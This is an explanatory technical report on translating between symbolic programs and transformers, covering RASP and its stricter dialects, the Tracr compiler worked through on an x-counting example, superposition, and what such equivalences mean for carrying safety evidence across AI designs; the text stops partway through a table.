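# Compiled and decompiled transformers, and the line between neural and symbolic AI

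## Transformers, symbolic programs and the supposed line between them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, the systems that produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. It does arithmetic using a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what it computes. People usually find these weights through an automatic procedure called training instead of writing them by hand. A symbolic program, the more familiar way to instruct a computer, is an explicit procedure over discrete, named variables that a person can read and, with patience, run on paper.

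Symbolic programs can sometimes be translated into transformers, and transformers into symbolic programs. Compiling a program means working out network weights that carry it out, without any training. Decompiling a network means deriving a program from its weights that describes what they compute. Both practices challenge the old division of artificial intelligence into "neural" and "symbolic" systems. The division matters in practice because people who want to know whether an AI system is safe may have to apply evidence from one design to another.

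### A transformer at work on four letters

One small task is to give, at each letter in a sequence, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the sequence x a c x, with a marker in front to show where it starts, the right answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A neural network does such a task with layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

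Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose the untrained network outputs 0.2 at the final x, where the answer is 0.5. The loss on that example is the squared error, 0.09. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss L with respect to every weight w, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all the slopes in one backward pass. After enough steps on enough sequences, the outputs are nearly right. This procedure lowers the loss whether or not a reader could make sense of the method the network learns.

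A transformer uses such layers to process sequences. It cuts the input into tokens (here, single letters) and gives each position a vector (a list of numbers). Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

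Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each position separately. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote the x-counting task as a three-line program and compiled it into a small transformer, so in this one case we can say what every number is for. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: five for the position, six for which token is there, and one that is always 1. The other two start empty, and the layers fill them in.

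An MLP layer fills the first by computing σ(xW₁)W₂ at each position, where x is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is the ReLU. In the compiled model, this tests whether the token is an "x", and the results along the sequence are 1, 0, 0, 1.

An attention layer fills the second in two steps. First it computes where each position reads from, as A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), where x is now the whole table of vectors, one row per position, and softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that sum to 1. In language models of this type, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. At the last letter, all four letters score equally, so each gets a share of 1/4. The second step, A x W_OV, carries information across in those shares, which gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the right answer. At the c, the same step gives (1 + 0 + 0)/3. Elhage and colleagues stress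 that where a position reads from, which depends on W_QK, is completely separable from what is carried across, which depends on W_OV. A full-sized model has many attention "heads" doing this in parallel in every layer. The compiled counter needs only one head and one MLP layer, but it contains an extra, idle layer of each kind because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate.

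A trained network need not keep each variable in its own coordinate. One could rotate the entire residual stream, and rotate every weight table that reads from or writes to it to match, so that the network behaves identically but no single coordinate encodes whether a token is an x.

### More variables than dimensions

The compiled counter gives each variable its own dimension. Large models can hardly do this because they have too few dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) points out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

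One solution is superposition, which stores more variables than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose the alphabet had five letters and only two dimensions were free to record which one is present. The letters could be assigned directions 72 degrees apart around a circle. If the letter x is present, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings are about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and about −0.81 along the other two, even though those letters are absent. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 sets all four false readings to zero and leaves x at 0.69. The scheme works because only one letter occupies a position at a time. If two letters with non-adjacent directions could be present together, the reading for the absent letter between them would be 0.62, while the readings for the two present letters would be only 0.19 each.

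Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that gradient descent can find arrangements of this kind without anyone designing them. They trained a tiny network to compress five variables into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. It represented more than two when each was rarely active, although the variables then interfered with one another.

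Researchers now disagree about how much of this goes on in real language models. For years the main sign of it was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in one open model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum writer inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to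 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, since each neuron can have one main job even when very many are at work. But it does mean that understanding individual neurons does not yet let a person read the model as a program, because there are too many neurons to work through by hand.

### What the two labels bundle together

In ordinary use, "symbolic" means explicit rules over discrete variables, written by people, while "neural" means numbers spread across many units, found by training. Each word therefore describes what a system consists of, how it stores its variables and where it came from. A system can be symbolic in one of these respects and neural in another.

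Towell and Shavlik's 1994 paper *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* drew the contrast mainly by origin. At one extreme was the hand-built classifier, which applies the rules its makers gave it. At the other was the system that generalizes from labelled examples with almost no prior knowledge of the subject. Some of the rival programs in the paper's own experiments don't fit neatly at either extreme. EITHER took in a set of written rules and corrected them against examples, changing the rules directly without using a network. It was therefore symbolic in form, but its rules came partly from training. The x-counter is the reverse case, a transformer whose weights did not come from training. Towell and Shavlik's own system, KBANN, began as rules and ended as a trained network.

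| System | Consists of | Stores a variable | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built expert system | Rules | As a named symbol | People wrote it |
| EITHER | Rules | As a named symbol | People wrote a draft, examples corrected it |
| The x-counter of Lindner and colleagues | Weights | In a dimension of its own | People wrote a program, a compiler translated it |
| KBANN | Weights | At first, in a unit of its own | People wrote a draft, gradient descent corrected it |
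| Typical language model | Weights | Across many units, to a disputed degree | Training |

Only the first and last rows clearly fit the labels "neural" and "symbolic". The rows in between could mean that the labels are ends of a scale, or merely that hybrids exist.

### Rules into networks and back, 1943 to 2018

Work connecting neural networks and logic is older than the field of AI. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a neuron as a unit that fires if enough of its excitatory inputs were active a moment before and none of its inhibitory inputs were, and otherwise does not fire. They proved that every net without loops has an exact description in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") with time delays added, and that every expression of that kind has a net that realizes it. For example, if a net receives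 the letters x a c x, one per time step, and has an input neuron that fires on x, an inner neuron can compute "the last letter was x and the one before it was not". That neuron fires just after the first and fourth letters.

McCulloch and Pitts could substitute, for a net that changes its connections as it learns, a fictitious net with fixed connections and the same behaviour. They wrote that neither of them took this formal equivalence for a factual explanation of what nerves do. They also noted that an indefinite number of differently wired nets realize any given expression. Both points apply whenever somebody decompiles a network, because a program can match a network's behaviour without matching its workings.

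Nets with loops can store information about earlier inputs. The logician Stephen Kleene found the 1943 paper's treatment of these nets obscure and worked out his own. Kleene (1951), *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a research memorandum whose published version appeared in 1956, matched such nets to finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. One with two states can track whether the number of x's so far is odd or even; on x a c x it would pass through odd, odd, odd, even. Kleene defined a class of patterns, the regular events, built from fixed-length patterns by alternation, sequence and repetition. He proved that nerve nets can detect every regular event and that no finite automaton can detect anything else. Nets of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can therefore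 produce any behaviour that a finite digital machine can. They cannot compute the fraction of x's in sequences of any length, because the number of possible fractions has no limit.

These results concerned what nets can do in principle, whereas KBANN translated a set of rules into a network and then trained it. Its rules took the form "A holds if B, C and D hold". Given facts became input units, intermediate conclusions became hidden units, final conclusions became output units and dependencies became weighted connections. The units used a smooth threshold, 1/(1 + e^−(s − b)), where s is the weighted sum of the inputs and b the bias. Connection weights of 4 and a bias of 10 make such a unit behave like the rule. With B, C and D all true, the sum is 12 and the output 0.88. With only two of them true, the sum is 8 and the output 0.12. The program then added connections with weights near zero,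 so that training could find what the rules had missed, and ran backpropagation on labelled examples.

KBANN's rules could not contain general variables of the "for every x" kind or refer back to themselves in a circle. On two problems of DNA sequence analysis, Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN classified new examples better than both methods that learned from examples alone and systems like EITHER. They also found that it could still benefit from rule sets containing a good deal of misinformation. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, they turned trained KBANN networks back into rules that came close to the networks' accuracy. It surely helped that each network had been built from rules, so its hidden units already stood for named conclusions.

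Networks that start from random weights give no such starting point for extracting rules. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers forward as memory, to tell which strings belong to a regular language. They then grouped the memory vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of an automaton. Ideally, a network that had learned to tell odd from even numbers of x's would have two clusters, and each x would move the memory vector from one to the other. But the same network could yield several different automata, all consistent with the examples, depending on how finely the vectors were clustered, so the quality of the extracted rules became a research problem in itself.

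In 2018, Gail Weiss and co-workers took up the older problem of extracting automata from recurrent networks. Transformers had no such familiar counterpart among abstract machines, so *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer.

### Evidence from one design, applied to another

Safety evidence is any test, proof, measurement or finding about a system's internals offered as a reason to think the system will behave acceptably. A growing share of it comes from studying the internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is a worry that outputs and written reasoning will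 reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Almost all of this work concerns transformers. Which of today's evidence would still apply to a future AI system with a different design?

The letter counter casts doubt on the idea that evidence about one neural system carries over to other neural systems but not to symbolic ones. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to count x's, tests it on a thousand sequences and finds the attention head that does the averaging. That finding can't apply to a recurrent network that keeps two running tallies, which is also neural but has no attention head. It might hold exactly for the compiled transformer, which is symbolic by origin. The developer can rerun the thousand tests on either replacement, but the old scores carry over only if there is some reason to think the replacement agrees with the trained transformer.

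Differences among neural networks have also mattered in practice. Elhage and colleagues had to approach transformers differently from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network on which earlier researchers had developed their methods. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, but 99 to 100% were interpretable after changes to the architecture alone, with the same model size and training data. Outsiders cannot tell how different the designs of the most capable systems are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) notes that some of Goodfire's work on neurons probably transfers to the laboratories' own models, but that the architectures of those models are not public.

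## RASP, a programming language for what transformers compute

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, restricts how information moves through a program. From an input of n tokens, a program can build only sequences of length n and tables of size n × n, and it has only one way to move a value from one position to another. Weiss and colleagues chose these limits to match a transformer, which applies each operation to the whole sequence at once and works layer by layer rather than token by token. A programmer can describe a method in RASP ("find the equal letters, then count them") without choosing any weights.

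Each operation mirrors a part of the network:

| Operation | Result on "hey" | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | [h, e, y] | The part of the input vector that records the token |
| `indices` | [0, 1, 2] | The part of the input vector that records the position |
| Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1` | [1, 2, 3] | An MLP layer |
| `s = select(indices, indices, <)` | A 3 × 3 table of true and false | The attention pattern of a head |
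| `aggregate(s, indices + 1)` | [0, 1, 1.5] | The averaging a head does with that pattern |
| `selector_width(s)` | [0, 1, 2] | One or two heads, followed by an MLP layer |

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test such as "equals" or "less than". It returns a table called a selector, in which row i, column j is true when the key at position j and the query at position i pass the test. `aggregate` then averages a sequence of values over the true entries in each row. A row with no true entries gives a default value, here 0. A row with a single true entry gives the corresponding value unchanged, so `aggregate` can copy letters as well as numbers.

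### Two programs worked by hand

Reversing a word takes two lines:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey" the keys are [0, 1, 2]. The length is [3, 3, 3], the same number at every position, so the queries are [2, 1, 0]. The selector is true where key and query are equal:

| | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h (query 2)** | F | F | T |
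| **e (query 1)** | F | T | F |
| **y (query 0)** | T | F | F |

Each row has one true entry, so aggregating the tokens gives y, e, h. The top row reads from a later position, which is allowed because RASP describes transformer encoders. In an encoder, every position can read from every other, unlike in models that generate text.

Computing the length requires a separate attention step. Each position attends to the whole input and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. For "hey", the average is 1/3, and an MLP layer takes the reciprocal to get 3.

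The histogram gives, for each letter, the number of times it occurs in the word. Its selector is `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which on "hello" gives:

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | T | F | F | F | F |
| **e** | F | T | F | F | F |
| **l** | F | F | T | T | F |
| **l** | F | F | T | T | F |
| **o** | F | F | F | F | T |

`selector_width` counts the true entries in each row, giving [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. An attention head cannot count them directly, because it averages values and the average of two 1s is the same as the average of one. Adding a marker in front of the word, which every row also selects, solves this. The head averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. For each l, the row selects three positions, so the average is 1/3, and an MLP layer computes 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2. For h, the average is 1/2 and the result is 1.

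Without a marker, position 0 has to stand in for it. But position 0 may already belong to the selection, so a second head has to check whether it does. Weiss and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why trained transformers direct so much attention to separator tokens, because a neutral position lets them count with one head instead of two.

### From a program to a number of layers and heads

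Each `aggregate` becomes one attention head, in a later layer than all of its inputs. Each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP layer where its inputs are available. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Reversal therefore needs two layers with one head each, because the length must be computed before `flip` can use it. The histogram needs one layer, with one head if there is a marker and two otherwise.

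A harder task is the double histogram, which gives, for each letter, the number of different letters that occur equally often. On "aaabbccdef" the answer is 1 at every a, 2 at every b and c, and 3 at d, e and f. The solution uses two layers and three heads. In the first layer, one head counts each letter's occurrences and another marks whether the letter has appeared before. The single head in the second layer needs both results to count the first appearances of letters with the same frequency.

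These numbers are upper bounds, because somebody may find a shorter program. They also don't specify the width of the vectors or the weights; Tracr, the compiler that produced the x-counter, later supplied both for part of the language. The layer rules help explain why a transformer gets worse when its MLP layers move to the bottom of the stack, as Ofir Press and co-workers reported in 2020. In RASP terms, each position has only its own token and place before the first aggregation, so extra elementwise steps at that stage have little information to use.

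### What transformers learned when trained on the same tasks

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and then trained ordinary transformers of exactly the predicted sizes, four per task. Each trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best of each four got more than 99.5% of the outputs right on every task but one, listing the tokens by frequency, where it got 95.99%. The predicted sizes were therefore big enough, or nearly so. To see whether they were bigger than necessary, the researchers also trained smaller networks:

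| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Average accuracy at that size | With one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% |
| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Check one type of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

Sorting got only slightly worse with one layer. The RASP program sorts tokens from any alphabet by counting how many others should come before each token, then moving the token to that position. The one-layer network instead spread its attention fairly evenly. It apparently counted how often each token occurred and computed the sorted order from those counts, which was feasible with only 100 possible tokens.

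The attention patterns also suggest that most of the networks learned methods different from those in the RASP programs. The patterns clearly matched the program's in only one of the eight tasks, the histogram with a marker. They partly matched in reversal, where the network computed the length differently. For the double histogram, the best network trained only on outputs reached 99.58% accuracy with patterns that did not match.

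The researchers then trained another network on the double histogram and penalized it for wrong attention as well as wrong outputs. The added loss was the mean squared difference between the network's attention and the program's selectors, multiplied by 100 because it was otherwise very small. This network reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention resembled the program's. The same training method gave 99.0% on sorting and 99.9% on listing by frequency.

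The 99.9% result shows that a real transformer of this size can carry out the program, and that gradient descent will find suitable weights when given the intermediate steps. It is not evidence that ordinary training would discover the program, and the result from the network trained only on outputs suggests that it would not. The rise from 99.58% does not isolate the benefit of the extra supervision, because the supervised network also trained for 250 epochs instead of 100.

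### Where RASP and real transformers part ways

A RASP program is a fixed list of operations. It cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A language model that generates text one token at a time does run in a loop, with each token added to its next input, but that loop is outside the network.

RASP is also weaker than a transformer because its selectors give every selected position equal weight, whereas softmax can give one position 0.7 and another 0.3. Checking that two types of brackets match takes four layers in pure RASP, with up to two heads in a layer. It would take three layers with one head each if RASP had an extra operation, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions.

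In other respects, RASP is more powerful than real transformers. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, object that it allows any computable function inside an MLP layer and any test inside `select`, although real attention scores are products of vectors. They also note that nobody knows whether softmax can give exactly equal weight to only the selected positions, as RASP does. RASP also sets no limit on numerical precision. To distinguish 2,000 matches from 2,001, the counting trick above has to distinguish 1/2001 from 1/2002, but those fractions round to the same number in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

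### Three stricter dialects

Researchers have since developed restricted dialects of RASP that they can prove things about. The proofs mostly concern formal languages, which are sets of strings. Recognizing a language means accepting exactly the strings in it.

**B-RASP**, or Boolean RASP, allows only true and false values. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) replaced averaging with a rule that each position reads only from the nearest or the farthest position that passes a test. This is enough to check that brackets nested at most two deep are balanced. The program marks each "(" that has a ")" directly after it, ignores those pairs, and checks that the remaining brackets pair up in the same way. In "(())", the program ignores the inner pair, and the outer pair then matches.

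Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that B-RASP programs recognize exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from single letters using alternation, sequence and "everything except", but without Kleene's repetition operator. The set of strings that repeat "ab" is star-free because it can be described without that operator, as the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither "aa" nor "bb". Parity, the odd-or-even task, is not star-free, so no B-RASP program can do it, although a two-state automaton can.

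The theorem also covers transformers whose heads each read from a single position. Every B-RASP program compiles into such a transformer, and every such transformer decompiles into a B-RASP program. Decompiling works whatever the weights, because the transformer can produce only finitely many different vectors, and true-or-false variables can record which one is present. Those variables need not stand for anything a reader would recognize. The theorem does not cover softmax, which real language models use.

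**C-RASP**, or Counting RASP, is Yang and Chiang's dialect for softmax. A position can count how many positions up to and including itself satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. It cannot single out one earlier position. To check whether brackets balance, a program keeps these tallies, shown here for "())(":

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(" so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
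| ")" so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More ")" than "("? | F | F | T | F |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because there was a violation. It works for brackets nested to any depth, which no B-RASP program can do.

Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a softmax transformer that works on inputs of any length. An attention head computes a count divided by i + 1 by spreading its attention evenly over a marker and the first i tokens. RASP would invert this value to recover the count. Their construction leaves the division in place, because two fractions with the same denominator have the same order as their numerators.

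C-RASP cannot compute parity either. It also cannot decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b, though this task looks much easier. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved both results in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, even for an extended C-RASP that can also use nearby and regularly spaced positions. B-RASP can easily do the second task by finding the nearest symbol that is not an e and checking whether it is a b, so neither dialect contains the other.

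**RASP-L**, or learnable RASP, has a more practical purpose. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) wanted programs that one set of weights can run at every input length. They conjectured that the tasks these programs solve are the ones on which trained transformers can handle inputs longer than those in training. In RASP-L, each position can only look backwards, and variables are 8-bit integers. A program can compare two position numbers or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do any other arithmetic on them. RASP allows halving a position number, for instance, but that could require different weights for each input length. Aggregation can take a minimum or maximum as well as an average.

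RASP-L can sort with a one-line program, and it can also copy a string in which no token repeats. After writing c in a copy of "a c d b", for example, the copying program finds c in the original and writes the token that follows it, d. This rule fails on "a b a a b" because the three a's are followed by b, a and b. The program would have to work out which token of the original it had reached, which requires arithmetic that RASP-L forbids.

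Zhou and colleagues knew of no RASP-L program for copying with repeats, but nobody had defined RASP-L fully enough to prove that none exists, as Huang and colleagues point out. Huang and colleagues did prove that an idealized transformer with similar limits on positions cannot copy with repeats. The number of bits it can carry from the first half of the input to the second grows only with the logarithm of the length, which is too few for an arbitrary string. The same argument rules out adding numbers of any length. Loops would avoid these limits. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives solutions for copying, parity and addition that apply one RASP-L step repeatedly.

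| Dialect | What a position reads | Can express | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | One position, the nearest or farthest that passes a test | Exactly the star-free languages | Parity |
| C-RASP | Counts over all positions so far | Comparisons of counts, such as balanced brackets | Finding the last symbol that is not an e |
| RASP-L | A selection of positions so far, with little arithmetic on position numbers | Programs that work at any length, such as sorting | Copying with repeated tokens (no known program) |

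### Rounding decides which dialect fits

In 2025 two exact results appeared for softmax transformers, and they disagree about what such transformers can do because they round differently.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) studied transformers that round every number to a fixed precision except the sums inside attention, which grow with the input. They proved that these transformers are equivalent to C-RASP, with programs that nest their counts k deep corresponding to transformers with k layers. They also proved that each added layer increases what the transformers can do. For example, a one-layer program can't distinguish "aabb" from "abab", because it can use only the letter totals and the final letter, which are the same in both strings. A second layer can distinguish them by counting the a's that come after a b.

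To test this, they trained transformers to track strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. The theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. One layer got 100% on three blocks and 22% on four; two layers got 100% on four and 51% on five. The boundary was less sharp at greater depths. Ten layers should be enough for twelve blocks but got only 62%, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

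Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, rounded the attention sums too. With finitely many numbers available, there is a smallest positive share of attention, so on a long enough input evenly spread attention rounds to zero everywhere. The resulting transformers can express only what can be stated in a logic whose one way of looking back is to check whether something held at some earlier position. They match automata that never return to a state once they have left it, so they cannot recognize parity or, unlike B-RASP, repetitions of "ab".

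Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. In its best run, the transformer scored 100% on all five languages inside the predicted class and on none of the seven outside it, with 52.1% on parity. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 100% on all twelve. The transformer results fit the prediction impressively well, but it is unclear whether they confirm the explanation. The test strings were short enough for attention to cover every position without its weights rounding to zero, so the limit used in the proof cannot be what made these transformers fail.

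The gap between the two results can be described simply in C-RASP. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers that round everywhere are equivalent to C-RASP₊, a fragment that allows only positive coefficients. A C-RASP₊ program can check that there are at least three a's, but not that there are as many a's as b's. The fragment expresses the same languages as Li and Cotterell's logic, sometimes in exponentially less space. For example, "at least 1,000 x's" is one short condition in C-RASP₊ but requires a thousand nested uses of "earlier" in the logic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) provides exact counterparts for heads that can attend only a fixed distance back, and for mixtures of those with ordinary heads.

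Other work suggests that C-RASP is too narrow, since it can compare counts only through linear inequalities and remainders. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) reports training softmax transformers to decide whether the number of a's, raised to a power from 1 to 5, is at least the number of b's. They scored 94% to 97% on the generalization test, although C-RASP cannot express the task for any power above 1. This result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which assumes rounding and covers all lengths at once. D-RASP, a dialect for decompiling trained networks, allows unequal attention weights, but *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that a fragment of it becomes equivalent to C-RASP once its values are rounded.

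C-RASP also assumes a fixed alphabet. It can compute the histogram of "hello" by keeping a separate count for each letter, but this method fails when the number of possible tokens is unlimited. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) adds a test for whether tokens at or near two positions match, which restores something close to the original `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`.

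The equivalences give little information about how large the translated object will be or how easy it is to check. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a width of about twice the number of variables for a transformer compiled from C-RASP, and notes that using nearly orthogonal directions might reduce this, which would amount to superposition. Verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every transformer and every specification, whether the transformer meets the specification. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) proposes C-RASP programs as readable stand-ins for transformers.

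## How Tracr turns a program into transformer weights

The theorems about RASP's dialects show that suitable weights exist. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, produces such weights for a slightly restricted form of RASP. A user gives it a program, the set of tokens that can occur and a maximum input length, and it returns a working transformer in which every weight has a known purpose. The x-counter from the start of this report is Tracr's main worked example, and its program, `frac_prevs`, reads:

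```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks the x's. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

### Working out what each variable can be

Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and arrows from each operation to the ones that use its result. Here `tokens` leads to `is_x`, `indices` leads to `prevs`, and both branches meet at `frac_prevs`.

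In the second step, the compiler lists every value that each node could take. The lists are finite because the alphabet and the maximum input length are finite and the operations are deterministic. For example, if the only letters are x and y and inputs have at most three letters, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The lists may also include values that never occur.

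These lists determine how many dimensions a variable needs in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets one dimension, which holds the number itself. Categorical encoding is the default, and Tracr requires it for the keys and queries of every selector. Averaging requires numerical encoding, which can represent a fraction such as the average of 1 and 0. Averaging the categorical codes for "a" and "c" gives half of each, which is not the code for any letter.

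### Lookup tables, staircases and attention grids

The third step translates each node on its own into an MLP or attention block, drawing on a library of hand-designed blocks.

An MLP block with categorical input works as a lookup table. The block for `is_x` needs a single neuron. Its input weight is 1 for the dimension "the token is x" and 0 for every other dimension, and its output weight writes the result to the `is_x` dimension.

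A function of two categorical variables needs one neuron for each pair of values. Reversing a word, for example, requires computing length − index − 1. The neuron for length 3 and index 0 computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p is 1 if the length is 3 and q is 1 if the index is 0. The result is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the neuron's output weight writes the answer, 2. With six possible lengths and five possible indices, the table takes 30 neurons. For functions of more variables, Tracr combines the variables two at a time, so the tables can grow very quickly.

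The compiler turns numerical functions into piecewise-linear blocks instead. One such block does the last step of RASP's counting trick, recovering the number of selected positions, w, from the head's output of 1/(1 + w). Suppose w can be 0, 1 or 2, so that the input is 1, 1/2 or 1/3. The compiler puts thresholds between these values, at 0.75 and about 0.42. Two ReLU neurons with large weights can make a steep step from 0 to 1 at each threshold. The block outputs 2, minus 1 for each threshold that the input exceeds. This step function matches 1/x − 1 at the three expected inputs but not between them. For an input of 0.4, the block would output 2 while the formula gives 1.5, but that input never occurs in the compiled model.

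For an attention block, the compiler builds a grid with one row per query value and one column per key value, writing 1 where the selector's test holds and 0 elsewhere. For `prevs`, the rows and columns both stand for positions 0 to 4, and the 1s fill the diagonal and one side of it. The grid becomes part of W_QK. W_OV has a single 1, which maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`.

### Why the input needs a marker in front

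RASP returns a default value when a selector row has no true entries. An attention head can't do this directly because its attention weights always sum to 1. If every score in a row is 0, softmax divides attention equally, so selecting nothing would have the same effect as selecting everything, as Lindner and colleagues explain in the compiler's documentation.

Tracr avoids this by requiring every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which serves as a harmless place to read from. The compiler gives the marker a score of 1/2, between the 0 of an unselected position and the 1 of a selected one. It then multiplies all scores by 100. For the letter a in "x a c x", the scores are:

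| | Marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | about 10⁻²² | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

If no position is selected, the marker's score of 50 is the highest, and the marker receives almost all the attention. For counting, Tracr raises the marker's score to that of a selected position, so every row includes the marker.

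Yang and Chiang object that softmax may be unable to reproduce RASP's selections exactly. Their objection still holds in principle, but on the short inputs Tracr handles, the error is far smaller than ordinary rounding error.

### From separate blocks to one network

Up to this point, the blocks exist only in Craft, an intermediate language between RASP and the final weights, much like assembly code. Craft is a small linear algebra library in which every dimension has a name, so a block can map `is_x` to `frac_prevs` before those variables have coordinates. Craft also doesn't depend on any particular transformer software.

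The fourth step assigns blocks to layers. The compiler places each block based on the longest path from the input to its node, then looks for blocks that can run in parallel. Because `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x`, its attention block must come after an MLP layer, which leaves the x-counter's first and last layers idle. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones. It needs no more layers than the x-counter, because the two fractions are computed in parallel and the last MLP, which is idle in the x-counter, does the subtraction. The layout is always correct, but a smaller one may exist, because the compiler uses rules of thumb instead of searching for the optimum.

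In the fifth step, the compiler gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, which here means its own coordinates. The variable keeps these coordinates throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it. In the sixth step, the compiler replaces variable names with coordinates, merges blocks that share a layer, and splits W_QK and W_OV into the separate query, key, value and output matrices that standard transformer software uses.

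### The x-counter, layer by layer

For the alphabet a, b, c, x and at most five letters, the compiled x-counter has these 14 dimensions, shown with their final contents on "x a c x":

| Dimension | Marker | x | a | c | x | Filled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token is a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Token is b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Token is c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Input |
| Token is x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Input |
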